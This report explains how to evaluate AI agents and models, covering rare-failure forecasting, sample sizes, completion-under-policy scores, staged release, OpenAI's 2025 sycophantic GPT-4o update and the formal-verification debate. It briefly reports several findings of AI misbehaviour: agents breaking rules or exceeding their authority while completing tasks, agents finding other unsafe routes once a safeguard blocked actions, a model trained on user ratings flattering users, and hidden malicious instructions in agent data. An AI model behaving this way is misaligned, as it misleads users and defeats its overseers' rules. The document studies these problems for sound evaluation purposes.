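Showing by the rule of three that a failure rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast such risks from far fewer queries. A query that gets a safe answer once may still have, say, a one in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful one. They estimated this chance for every query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then took the ten queries with the highest chances, fitted a line relating chance to rarity (on a transformed scale), and extended it to predict the highest chance in a much larger set of queries.

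One study used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. A tenfold error is large, but such a forecast can still distinguish a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million. The models tested are now old. The test queries and the larger set also came from the same source, so the study doesn't show that the method works when real users behave differently.

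A newer method is more accurate but needs access to the model's internal probabilities. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied failures that safety training had made rare. They reversed the effect of the training and went further in that direction until the failure was common, then counted failures in the altered model and used the result to calculate the original model's rate. With about 1,000 graded answers for each measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, which could take hundreds of thousands of answers. One of the other four was about eight times too low. The evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one small model, so for now these estimates are better for deciding where to test further than for showing that a limit has been met.

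### Typical sample sizes

The figures below assume independent trials and 95% confidence. Those for comparing two versions also assume that the versions disagree on 7% of tasks, and that the comparison should have an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion.

| Criterion | Question | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | What is the completion rate, to within 3 points, if it is around 80%? | About 700 tasks |
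| Usefulness | How often does the policy succeed three times out of three, to within 5 points? | About 400 tasks, with three runs each |
| Usefulness | Is the new version better, if the true gain is 3 points? | About 600 shared tasks, or 2,400 separate tasks for each version |
| Usefulness | Is the cheaper version less than 2 points worse, if the two are really equal? | About 1,400 shared tasks |
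| Usability | Which faults affect one user in three? | 5 people, for an 87% chance of seeing each fault |
| Usability | Can at least 90% of users complete the task? | 29 people if nobody fails, or about 180 for an 80% chance of passing when the true rate is 95% |
| Safety | Is the failure rate below 1 in 100? | 300 trials without a failure |
| Safety | Is it below 1 in 1,000? | 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one |
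| Safety | Is it below 1 in 10,000? | 30,000 trials without a failure |

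## Reaching a decision from the three sets of results

A team must use the results of its usefulness, usability and safety tests to decide whether to release this version, release another, or keep the present process. It can add up weighted scores, set a minimum for each criterion, count only the tasks that succeed on several criteria at once, or discard any version that another version beats. These methods can lead to different decisions from the same data.

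In a hypothetical example, a shop runs two refund agents on the same 500 test claims. A program checks whether each claim was resolved correctly and whether the agent broke any of the shop's written rules.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 410 (82%) | 445 (89%) |
| Broke no rule | 485 (97%) | 450 (90%) |
| Did both | 400 (80%) | 405 (81%) |
| Completed the task but broke a rule | 10 | 40 |
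| Broke no rule but didn't complete the task | 85 | 45 |
| Did neither | 5 | 10 |

B completes 35 more claims than A and breaks rules on 35 more.

### Adding up weighted scores

A weighted sum turns the two rates into one score:

score = w × compliance rate + (1 − w) × completion rate

With equal weights (w = 0.5), both agents score 89.5%. A scores higher if compliance gets more than half the weight, and B scores higher if it gets less. The shop can therefore use the formula to choose between them only after deciding how much a broken rule matters compared with an unfinished claim.

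A weighted sum uses all the results and lets a large gain make up for a small loss, which is often reasonable. Few shops would reject an agent that takes a second longer to reply if it settles twice as many claims. Publishing the weights also gives people who disagree something specific to dispute.

The disadvantage of a weighted score is that it also allows trade-offs nobody would want. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) object in *Beyond Task Completion* that existing frameworks let every measure offset every other, so an agent can skip an authorisation check and still get credit for a success. An agent can also earn a high compliance score by achieving very little. In *HarmonyGuard*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a web agent without extra safeguards. It followed the rules on user consent 88.7% of the time, but finished only 3.4% of tasks while following them. If compliance made up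 half of the overall score, that agent would get 44 points out of 100 for compliance alone.

A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its actual influence. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models treat their users. A language model played teenagers and adults in conversations of up to six turns, and an automatic grader checked each conversation for one helpful or harmful behaviour, such as helping a student reason through a problem or encouraging a lonely user to depend on the model. Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed the helpful behaviour in 68.7% of those checked for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those checked for one.

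The models' helpfulness scores ranged from 59.2% to 75.1%, a spread of 15.9 points, while their harm-avoidance scores ranged from 29.8% to 68.4%, a spread of 38.6 points. In an equally weighted average, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would contribute about 19 points for harm avoidance and 8 for helpfulness. Harm avoidance would therefore have more than twice as much influence on the ranking.

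The weights within a criterion can also change a ranking. ImpactBench draws on 26 smaller benchmarks of different sizes. GPT-5.6 Luna came second at avoiding harm when every conversation counted equally and fourth when every benchmark did, although only 0.8 points separated second place from fourth. The helpfulness ranking was the same either way.

Small differences like these also depend on the grader, which agreed with the majority of expert reviewers in 83.3% of the cases they checked (Cohen's kappa 0.667). Pairs of experts gave the same answer between 44% and 73% of the time on four measures that several of them rated. Differences of less than a point are therefore poor grounds for choosing between models.

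### Setting minimum bars

If each criterion has a minimum bar, a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another. Suppose the shop requires the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of claims with a broken rule to be below 5%. Agent A broke rules on 3% of claims. Its upper limit is 4.9%, using an interval formula that remains reliable near zero, so it passes this bar. Agent B broke rules on 10% of claims and its upper limit is 12.9%, so it fails whatever its other results.

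Using the upper limit means that an agent fails unless the test provides enough evidence that its rate is low. If the shop had tested A on only 200 claims and found the same 3% rate, the limit would have been 6.4% and A would have failed. A team that wants to show a low rate therefore has a reason to run a larger test.

With a bar, a small difference in results can reverse the decision. With one more violation, A's limit would have been 5.1%, and the shop would have rejected it. Every bar has this weakness, but a team with a result this close can run more trials, provided it decided in advance when to do so and how to analyse the combined data. Bars also don't account for how far a version exceeds the minimum, so a team can't use them to choose between two versions that both pass.

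One remedy is to set bars for some criteria and then pick the version that does best on another. Reinforcement learning has a formal version of this, the constrained Markov decision process, in which the learning algorithm looks for the policy π that will

maximise E[R(π)] subject to E[C(π)] ≤ d

R is the total reward in a run, C measures the total harm in that run, and d is the limit on C. E means the average over many runs.

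The sorting arm's reward was a weighted sum that subtracted five points for a collision, so sorting 100 parts an hour with one collision scored higher than sorting 90 with none. If the engineer instead limits collisions to one every ten hours, the faster policy doesn't qualify.

Many algorithms solve the constrained problem by finding a suitable weight automatically. They train the policy to maximise

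E[R(π)] − λ × (E[C(π)] − d)

and raise λ, the price of harm, whenever the cost is above the limit. When the cost is below the limit, they lower λ again. The engineer has to choose an acceptable collision rate instead of guessing what a collision is worth in sorted parts. For these two policies, the guess of five was too low to change the outcome, since the slower policy wins only if a collision costs more than ten points.

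If the limit applies only to the average number of collisions per hour, some hours can still exceed it. For example, the arm could run the fast policy for one hour in every ten and the slow one for the rest. It would sort 91 parts an hour on average and meet the limit exactly, but all the collisions would happen in the fast hours. Workers nearby would reasonably want a limit for every hour. A policy that met the limit in training still has to be tested, because the real workplace may differ from the simulation.

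### Counting only clean completions

Bars on separate rates don't show whether an agent completes tasks and follows the rules at the same time. Completion under policy (CuP) measures this directly. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, introduced it for agents that work in web browsers. For each task t,

CuP_t = C_t × 1[V_t = 0]

where C_t is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, V_t is the number of rule violations, and the last term is 1 when there are none. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

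The two separate rates only narrow down what CuP can be:

max(0, completion + compliance − 1) ≤ CuP ≤ min(completion, compliance)

CuP can't exceed the completion rate or the compliance rate, because every clean completion counts towards both. It is lowest when no unfinished task also has a violation, because the two kinds of failure then rule out the most tasks. Agent A's CuP is therefore between 79% (82% + 97% − 100%) and 82%, and agent B's is between 79% and 89%. The shop can't work out B's CuP with any precision from the published rates, so it needs the results for each task.

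Levy and colleagues tested three agents, all running on GPT-4o, on 375 tasks with a total of 3,057 rules. The tasks included creating a project and updating a customer record, and the rules included not deleting anything without permission. Average completion was 24.3% and average CuP was 15.0%, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. For these scores, each agent had three attempts at each task. No agent completed more than 5% of the tasks on all three attempts without breaking a rule.

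CuP fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with more than five, while completion hardly changed, so a team that measured only completion would have missed the drop. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in coding. The strongest agent tested followed 70.1% of individual rules but passed every check on only 19.0% of tasks. The tasks had about eight rules each, so if violations had been independent, the agent would have followed every rule on about 6% of them. The violations must have clustered in certain tasks, and a team could look for what those tasks have in common.

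### How current agents do

The web agents of 2024 are out of date. In *SkillHarness*, Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested a newer, small model, GPT-5.4-mini, on part of the same benchmark, ST-WebAgentBench. It completed 17.5% of tasks, with a CuP of 14.2%. When it could use skills learned from earlier attempts, including warnings about risky actions, it completed 38.9%, with a CuP of 31.3%. About four fifths of its completions were clean in both cases, compared with about three fifths for the 2024 agents. The tasks were not exactly the same, so the comparison is rough.

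Stronger models do better on office tasks with structured tools. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks, such as correcting a customer's order. A system passed a task only if it met every requirement, including taking the right actions in the right order and making no forbidden changes. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 83.6% of tasks, and the two weakest passed 64.3%.

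On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, the agents obeyed every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In nearly three quarters of the failed attempts, they did nothing prohibited but left out a step, entered the wrong detail or gave an inadequate reply. A shop that looked only at the 91.2% would think it had a safe and nearly finished product. The joint score of 66.8% shows that the agents still need a lot of improvement, and the separate scores show that they mostly need to get better at completing tasks properly.

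Other tests are harder. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), eight models made up to four attempts each at 644 tasks that tempted them to exceed their authority. The average rate of clean success was 33.7%. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run was a clean success, so most of the tasks could be finished without breaking the rules.

### What a joint measure leaves out

Measuring task success jointly with other requirements can reverse the ranking of two models. Cao and colleagues re-examined successful runs on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. They gave credit only if the agent had also followed the rules, described them correctly, reported data accurately, done what it said it had done, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed this stricter test, depending on the model and the type of task. On retail tasks,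 Mistral Large 3 originally scored 68% and Kimi K2 Thinking 61%, but under the stricter test Mistral scored 16% and Kimi 27%.

An automatic grader made these judgements, but the researchers checked all 131 airline successes it had rejected and agreed with it at least about 94% of the time. The models are no longer current, so the percentages matter less than the reversal.

The joint measure adds little when the test for success already catches violations. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a forbidden change usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task fails anyway. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports that 1 of 152 successes broke a rule in one set of runs, and 10 of 189 in another. On AgentDojo, where agents face malicious instructions hidden in their data, 71 of 570 successes broke a rule. A team can check a sample of its successes by hand to find out whether its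 own test already catches violations.

CuP also treats all violations alike. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a perfect score on τ²-bench, and found a violation in 48 of them. But across all the model's runs, most violations consisted of the agent writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This broke the instructions but often didn't affect the outcome. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own method and suggest weighting violations by risk. A simpler solution is to calculate CuP twice, once for the serious rules and once for all of them. As with pass bars, the shop should decide which rules are serious before it sees the results.

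CuP also gives a task the same zero whether the agent harmlessly gives up or pays a stranger. It favours agent B in the shop's test because B has five more clean completions than A, and B's 35 additional violations don't lower its score. CuP is a good measure of how much acceptable work an agent does, and it gives no credit for over-refusal. But the shop also needs the total number of violations, including those in tasks the agent failed to complete.

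### Keeping every option that nothing beats

The fourth method uses no weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto set. Someone who cares only about these criteria has no reason to choose an option outside this set.

Agents A and B are both in the set, since each beats the other on one criterion. Suppose the shop has two more agents:

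| Agent | Completed | Broke no rule | In the Pareto set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 97% | Yes |
| B | 89% | 90% | Yes |
| C | 80% | 94% | No, because A is better on both |
| D | 85% | 93% | Yes |

The shop can drop C without discussing its priorities. D never has the highest weighted sum of the two rates, whatever the weights. With equal weights, D scores 89%, while A and B each score 89.5%. A scores highest if compliance gets more weight, and B does if completion gets more. But if the shop needs at least 84% completion and 92% compliance, D is the only agent that qualifies. A team that ranks its options by a weighted sum can therefore overlook a good compromise.

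Sometimes only one model is in the Pareto set, which settles the choice. In the study by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on both helpfulness and avoiding harm, so no weighting of the two scores could put another model ahead. But which models are in the set depends on how testers calculate each score. If a buyer could not use either GPT model, the set would include both Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, since Sonnet was more helpful and Grok slightly better at avoiding harm. When every benchmark counted equally, however, Sonnet led on both scores and Grok dropped out.

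More often the set contains several options, and it grows as a team adds criteria, because with enough criteria almost every option is best on one of them. Banerjee and colleagues plotted success against tokens (the units of text a model processes), response time and tool calls. On the token chart, Gemini 3.8 Flash dominated every other system because it had the highest success rate and used the fewest tokens. On the response-time chart, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was also in the set because it was the fastest, although it passed only 64.3% of tasks. A team should therefore apply its minimum bars first and compare only the options that pass.

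Tracked criteria such as cost also belong in this comparison. In the same tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and cost $16.12 for the full set of tasks, while Claude Opus 5 came second and cost $191.00.

Chance differences can determine whether an option is in the non-dominated set. An agent that leads another by one task out of 500 on one criterion is technically not dominated by it, but that lead is too small to show a real difference. Teams should treat differences smaller than the margin of error as unresolved and use the other criteria to decide.

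### The shop's decision

To choose between A and B, the shop should first check which differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If the agents' results on the shared claims overlapped as little as possible, the margin of error would be 4.7 points for B's 7-point lead in completion and 3.1 points for A's 7-point lead in compliance. Both leads exceed even these margins, so they are probably real. B's lead in CuP is only one point. If the agents' CuP results differed on 35 claims, the margin would be 2.3 points, so this lead could easily be due to chance.

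The weighted sum gives a tie, CuP gives B a slight but unreliable lead, and both agents are in the Pareto set. Only the bar clearly separates them. The shop set the bar before the test, so B is rejected for failing to meet it.

The shop also has 120 first-time customers test each agent. They have to correct a wrong order number and reach a clerk without help. With A, 84 succeed (70%), and with B, 90 succeed (75%). The difference is 5 points plus or minus 11, so the test doesn't show which agent is easier to use. The shop would need about 1,250 customers for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points. It has no reason to run a test that large, because a small advantage in usability wouldn't make up for B's failure on a blocking criterion.

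The user test shows much more clearly that neither agent met the shop's requirement that at least 90% of customers succeed. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, an agent could have had at most 6 failures among 120 customers. A had 36 and B had 30. A is the better candidate, but the shop can't release it yet.

The shop should next find out where customers got stuck, fix the problem and test A with new customers. If the fix changes A's instructions or tools, the shop should also rerun the 500 claims and add some new ones. A must then pass the remaining blocking test by making no payments in 300 fraud attempts. The 5% bar can't replace that test, because a single payment to a stranger may matter more than all of A's 15 violations.

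### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The shop's thresholds worked because its tests measured the problem that mattered. OpenAI's tests didn't measure the important problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review that each update went through:

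- Automated tests measured mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to the model to see whether anything seemed wrong, a step they called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests could block a release. They mostly covered harm caused by malicious users, along with questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but mainly to track progress.
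- For the most advanced models, further tests covered severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Red teams examined these models and any risky new product features.
- A small share of users received the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how they used the product.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users' stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse.

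The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to limit the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

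OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call". Under its new rules, problems with false statements, deception, reliability or personality could block a release even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem came from indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also promised to test for flattery before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, publish the known limitations of each update, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. These are commitments from the company that made the mistake, so they don't show that the new process works.

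### When the evidence conflicts

OpenAI's favourable and unfavourable evidence may have been compatible, because users can like a flattering model's replies even when something is wrong with them. The A/B test showed that users liked the replies, while the testers suspected a problem. A larger A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have helped show whether the replies deserved it.

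The A/B test was also a weak check on this update, because the update had been trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will also raise its score on a test that measures approval. The testers' impressions were less precise than the ratings but more independent of the training.

This doesn't mean every doubt should stop a release. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well, so we can't judge from this case how reliable such feelings are. People also often dislike a change simply because it is new, which is a reason not to let any one uneasy tester block a release indefinitely.

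A better rule is to pause the release and test whether the doubt is justified. Suppose a clerk says the shop's new agent "sounds too eager to please". The shop could take 200 past refund claims that it rightly declined, run the old and new agents on them, and count how often each agent suggests that a refund may still be possible. If the new agent does this more often, the shop has found a fault its other tests missed. If not, the shop can ask the clerk for examples and run one more test before releasing the agent. Testing would delay the release by a few days, which does far less harm than misleading thousands of customers.

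When a doubt is hard to test quickly, the decision should depend on how bad the harm could be and whether the shop can undo it. The shop can release the agent to a few customers and monitor how it behaves if the worst outcome is an awkward tone, but it should delay the release if customers could lose money they need.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the damage from faults that testing missed. OpenAI's A/B test was a stage of this kind, but the company then released the new version to everyone within about a day, before spending two days watching how people used it.

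Once agent A has passed its tests, the shop could release it as follows. The figures are invented and assume 10,000 claims a month.

| Stage | Claims | Chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that occurs once in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks approve every payment | 1,000 | 63% |
| The agent pays up to £50 alone, on 5% of a month's claims | 500 | 39% |
| The same, on 25% of a month's claims | 2,500 | 92% |
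| The agent handles all claims within its limits | 10,000 a month | Over 99% |

The early stages limit how many customers are affected, but with so few customers, a rare harm may not appear. A month without any observed harm at 5% is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The shop should assign claims to the agent at random within each stage, because starting with easy claims or volunteers would make the early results look too good.

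Each stage also needs a stopping rule written in advance. One payment to a stranger should halt the release at once. The shop could also halt it if at least 24 of the 500 claims in the second stage involve an ordinary violation. If A's true violation rate is still the 3% found in testing, chance alone would trigger this halt only about 2% of the time. If the rate has doubled to 6%, the release would be halted nearly 90% of the time. A shop that checks after every few claims would need a stricter threshold, because frequent checks produce more false alarms.

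### Measuring after release

The shop has to keep measuring once the agent handles all its claims, because the conditions of the test won't last. Customers learn what to say to it, fraudsters try new methods, and the company that supplies the model may update it. The main measurements can follow the three criteria:

- *Usefulness.* The shop sends a random 5% of claims to clerks and compares how many each group settles correctly and how long this takes. Without the comparison, it couldn't tell whether a fall in the agent's results came from the agent or from a difficult month.
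- *Usability.* The shop records how many customers give up, ask for a clerk or have to correct the agent. It repeats a small user test after every change to the screen, since its records won't show why people got stuck.
- *Safety.* A program checks every payment against the written rules. Clerks also read a random sample of conversations, including ones that led to no complaint.

Ratings and complaints can reveal problems that nobody listed. User feedback during the first weekend helped show that OpenAI's update had gone wrong. But ratings have the same weakness after release as before it, and a flattering agent may receive few complaints. The shop should investigate when ratings fall or complaints rise, but it should not treat good ratings as proof that the agent has no problems.

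When a measurement crosses its limit, someone needs the authority and the means to act. The shop should keep the previous version ready to run, practise switching back to it, and know how long that takes. OpenAI reduced the flattery within hours by changing the model's instructions, but fully returning to the old version took another day. For an agent that pays refunds, switching back stops new mistakes but doesn't recover money already paid. The £50 limit therefore matters as much as the ability to switch back, and the shop should raise it only when the records from the previous stage support an increase.

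## How these checks relate to formal safety evaluation

The shop's tests estimate how its agent behaves on a sample of claims, customers and fraud attempts. Formal safety evaluation covers three other questions: whether a system obeys a precise rule in every case a mathematical model allows, whether it could help someone cause a catastrophe, and whether all the evidence together justifies using it. Practical test results help answer each question in a different way.

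### Writing a safety rule as a formula

Verification needs a rule that a program can check. Temporal logic is a notation for rules about what happens over time. In this notation, "always keep 5 cm from the person" becomes

G (d(t) ≥ 5)

where d(t) is the distance in centimetres between the robot arm and the nearest part of the person at time t, and G means "at every moment". Another symbol, F, means "at some moment". The two can be combined, so that G (released → F settled) requires every object the gripper releases to come to rest eventually.

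Signal Temporal Logic, a version for measured quantities, also gives each run a margin:

margin = (smallest d(t) during the run) − 5

If the arm's distances in one run are 40, 18, 6.2 and 25 cm, the margin above the 5 cm minimum is 1.2 cm. If the smallest distance is 4 cm, the margin is −1 cm and the arm has broken the rule. A near miss and a comfortable pass both count as zero violations, but their margins differ.

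When a specification joins several rules with "and", its margin is the smallest of their margins. But margins in different units, such as 2 centimetres and 2 newtons, are not comparable. *SafeVLA-Bench* therefore divides the size of each violation by a fixed amount for that rule and caps the result at 1. For a force limit of 200 newtons, the fixed amount is 200 newtons, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005, one of 300 scores 0.5, and anything from 400 upwards scores 1. This puts the scores on one scale, but a score of 1 for a tilted cup does not mean the same amount of harm as a score of 1 for a hard collision.

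### The gap between success and safety

SPECOLA, the tool that Mensah and Kress-Gazit released in October 2026, connects to nine simulators and robot benchmarks, finds the quantities each one can report, and calculates margins while a policy runs. SafeVLA-Bench applies the same logic to finished runs. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses pass-or-fail rules, some of which depend on events much earlier in the run. One rule forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching anything clean until the robot has been sanitised. A check of the final scene would miss a violation.

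All three tools find policies that complete their tasks while breaking rules. In one of SPECOLA's tests, two policies had to turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. One succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and the other in all 50, but 42 and 47 of those successes, respectively, exceeded a force limit of 140 newtons, always while a gripper finger was pressing the stove's button. The limit comes from a technical specification for robots that work alongside people, but here the robot was pressing a button. Mensah and Kress-Gazit then wrote a more permissive rule, which allows the force to rise above 140 newtons if it falls back within half a second and stays below 280. Only 15 and 12 of the successful runs broke this rule. The share of the first policy's successes that counted as violations fell from 86% to 31%, although the robot's behavior was the same.

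SafeVLA-Bench covers more policies. On tabletop tasks, 15 policies had success rates above 90%, yet each broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. On kitchen tasks, nine policies broke a rule in 38% to 56% of their successful runs. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate on the kitchen tasks but ranked sixth for safety. Some of the gap between success and safety may come from the tasks themselves. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so the rule may forbid something the task requires.

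A policy that does more has more chances to break a rule, so Huang and colleagues divided violations by the number of opportunities, such as grasps and releases. On tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations (a correlation of −0.99). On the harder kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, but with only five policies this could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that more capable robots are more dangerous. Still, a buyer can't assume that a policy with a high success rate is safe.

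SafeVLA-Bench has no people in its scenes, so it could not test the 5 cm rule, and its safety rate does not certify that a policy is physically safe.

### Checking runs and proving a property

Checking recorded runs against a formula is testing, even when the formula is precise. A hundred runs with positive margins show only that the arm kept its distance in those runs. A proof covers every starting position and every disturbance that a mathematical model of the arm and its surroundings allows.

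Formal safety evaluation usually uses a model of the system to calculate all the states the system could reach. If none of those states is unsafe, the controller is certified for that model (*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, 2026).

Suppose the arm starts anywhere between 20 and 30 cm from a person who keeps still. At each step the policy halves the difference between the current distance and a target of 10 cm, and the motors add an error of up to 1 cm either way:

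next distance = 10 + 0.5 × (distance − 10) + error

| Step | Smallest possible distance | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| 1 | 14 cm | 21 cm |
| 2 | 11 cm | 16.5 cm |
| 3 | 9.5 cm | 14.25 cm |

The smallest distance keeps shrinking but never falls below 8 cm, because the worst possible step from 8 cm ends at 8 cm. This shows, as no number of test runs could, that the arm obeys the rule indefinitely from every starting point in the range, with a margin of at least 3 cm.

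The proof depends on the error staying within 1 cm. If the motors can be off by 3 cm, the worst case is 12, 8, 6, 5 and 4.5 cm, and the arm breaks the rule at the fifth step. Practical tests are needed to measure the real arm's errors and find out whether people near it keep still.

A learned policy is seldom as simple as this formula. Verification tools usually calculate a region that is guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach, but may also include states it can't. If that region overlaps the unsafe one, the policy may still be safe, so the result is inconclusive. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, tried a new method on 12 standard control problems. The required property holds in eight of them, and the method certified six of those eight, more than any of the five other tools, taking between half a second and 14 minutes for each. None of the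 tools could certify a drone whose state takes 12 numbers to describe.

Verifying a network by itself is easier but proves less. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, notes that tools of this kind can't establish that the whole system stays safe over time. The largest network in the 2026 verification contest classifies images and has 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The task is to prove that specified changes to an image's pixels can't make the network misclassify it. Large language models have billions of parameters, and nobody has a formula for "gives good advice" that a verifier could use.

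### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers nevertheless want proof that advanced AI is safe, or at least a calculated limit on its risk. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using three components to provide this. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the arm, these are the equation, the 5 cm rule and the calculation in the table.

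Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. OpenAI had spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also apply to real use only if the inputs are similar to those tested. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before engineers understood the theory well enough to bring the rate below 0.4%.

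Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules to build such a model from, and that accurate data about the starting conditions would be hard to get. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose guarantee covered its software but not the landing.

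Hatfield-Dodds also objects that proofs often treat computer arithmetic as exact when it involves rounding. This is a real difficulty, though the talk goes too far in calling such proofs irrelevant. In earlier years of the verification competition, one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it with an example that worked only within the rounding tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. The organisers changed the rules in 2026 so that such an example can no longer overturn a proof.

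*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach by arguing that a world model can be cautious without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can then compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller if they diverge. This is a good answer for the arm, since a sensor could halt it whenever the error exceeds 1 cm.

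This answer is weaker for the refund agent, because nobody has equations for what customers might say or what would count as misleading them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on world models with formal guarantees and acknowledges that some kinds remain hard to construct. Both sides of the dispute accept that a guarantee is only as good as its model. They disagree about how far such models can extend beyond well-understood machines, which make up most of the successful examples so far.

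A specification can also leave out something people want. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) distinguish this requirement gap from the model gap, which is the difference between the assumed and real surroundings. A proof does not close either gap. In their example, an agent processes its first four-figure refund before someone realises that large refunds need human approval. User tests and trial releases reveal such omissions, and the team can then correct the specification and verify the system again.

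### Proving the code around the policy

It is more realistic for the shop to prove things about the ordinary software between the language model and the money. If the payment tool rejects any payment above £50 or without a completed identity check, the shop can prove that no message from the model will get such a payment through. The proof holds however the model works, but it relies on the identity check, which a fraudster with stolen details might pass.

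But blocking bad actions doesn't ensure good results. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of agents built on language models. In one, which used τ-bench, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks then ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty. Still, the shop should rerun its usefulness tests after adding a block, and look for new kinds of violation.

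Writing the rules is another source of error. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from plain English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A wrong formula can still pass a verifier. The shop can catch some mistakes by testing each formula on past cases that clerks have judged acceptable or unacceptable.

### Testing for severe risks

Severe-risk tests measure the most a model could do for someone who wants to cause great harm. Developers publish frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the framework Anthropic introduced in 2023. At its second level, a model shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for biological weapons, but the information is unreliable or no more useful than a search engine or textbook. At the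 third level, a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources that don't use AI, or shows a limited ability to act autonomously. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm. For models that could open new routes, it also requires safeguards during development.

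These thresholds, like usefulness, depend on comparing what people can do with and without the model. Suppose biology students plan a difficult laboratory procedure, and those with the model succeed twice as often as those without. A company selling a research assistant would consider this result valuable, but it is a hazard if the procedure is a step towards a weapon. High capability therefore improves the result of the usefulness evaluation and worsens that of the safety evaluation.

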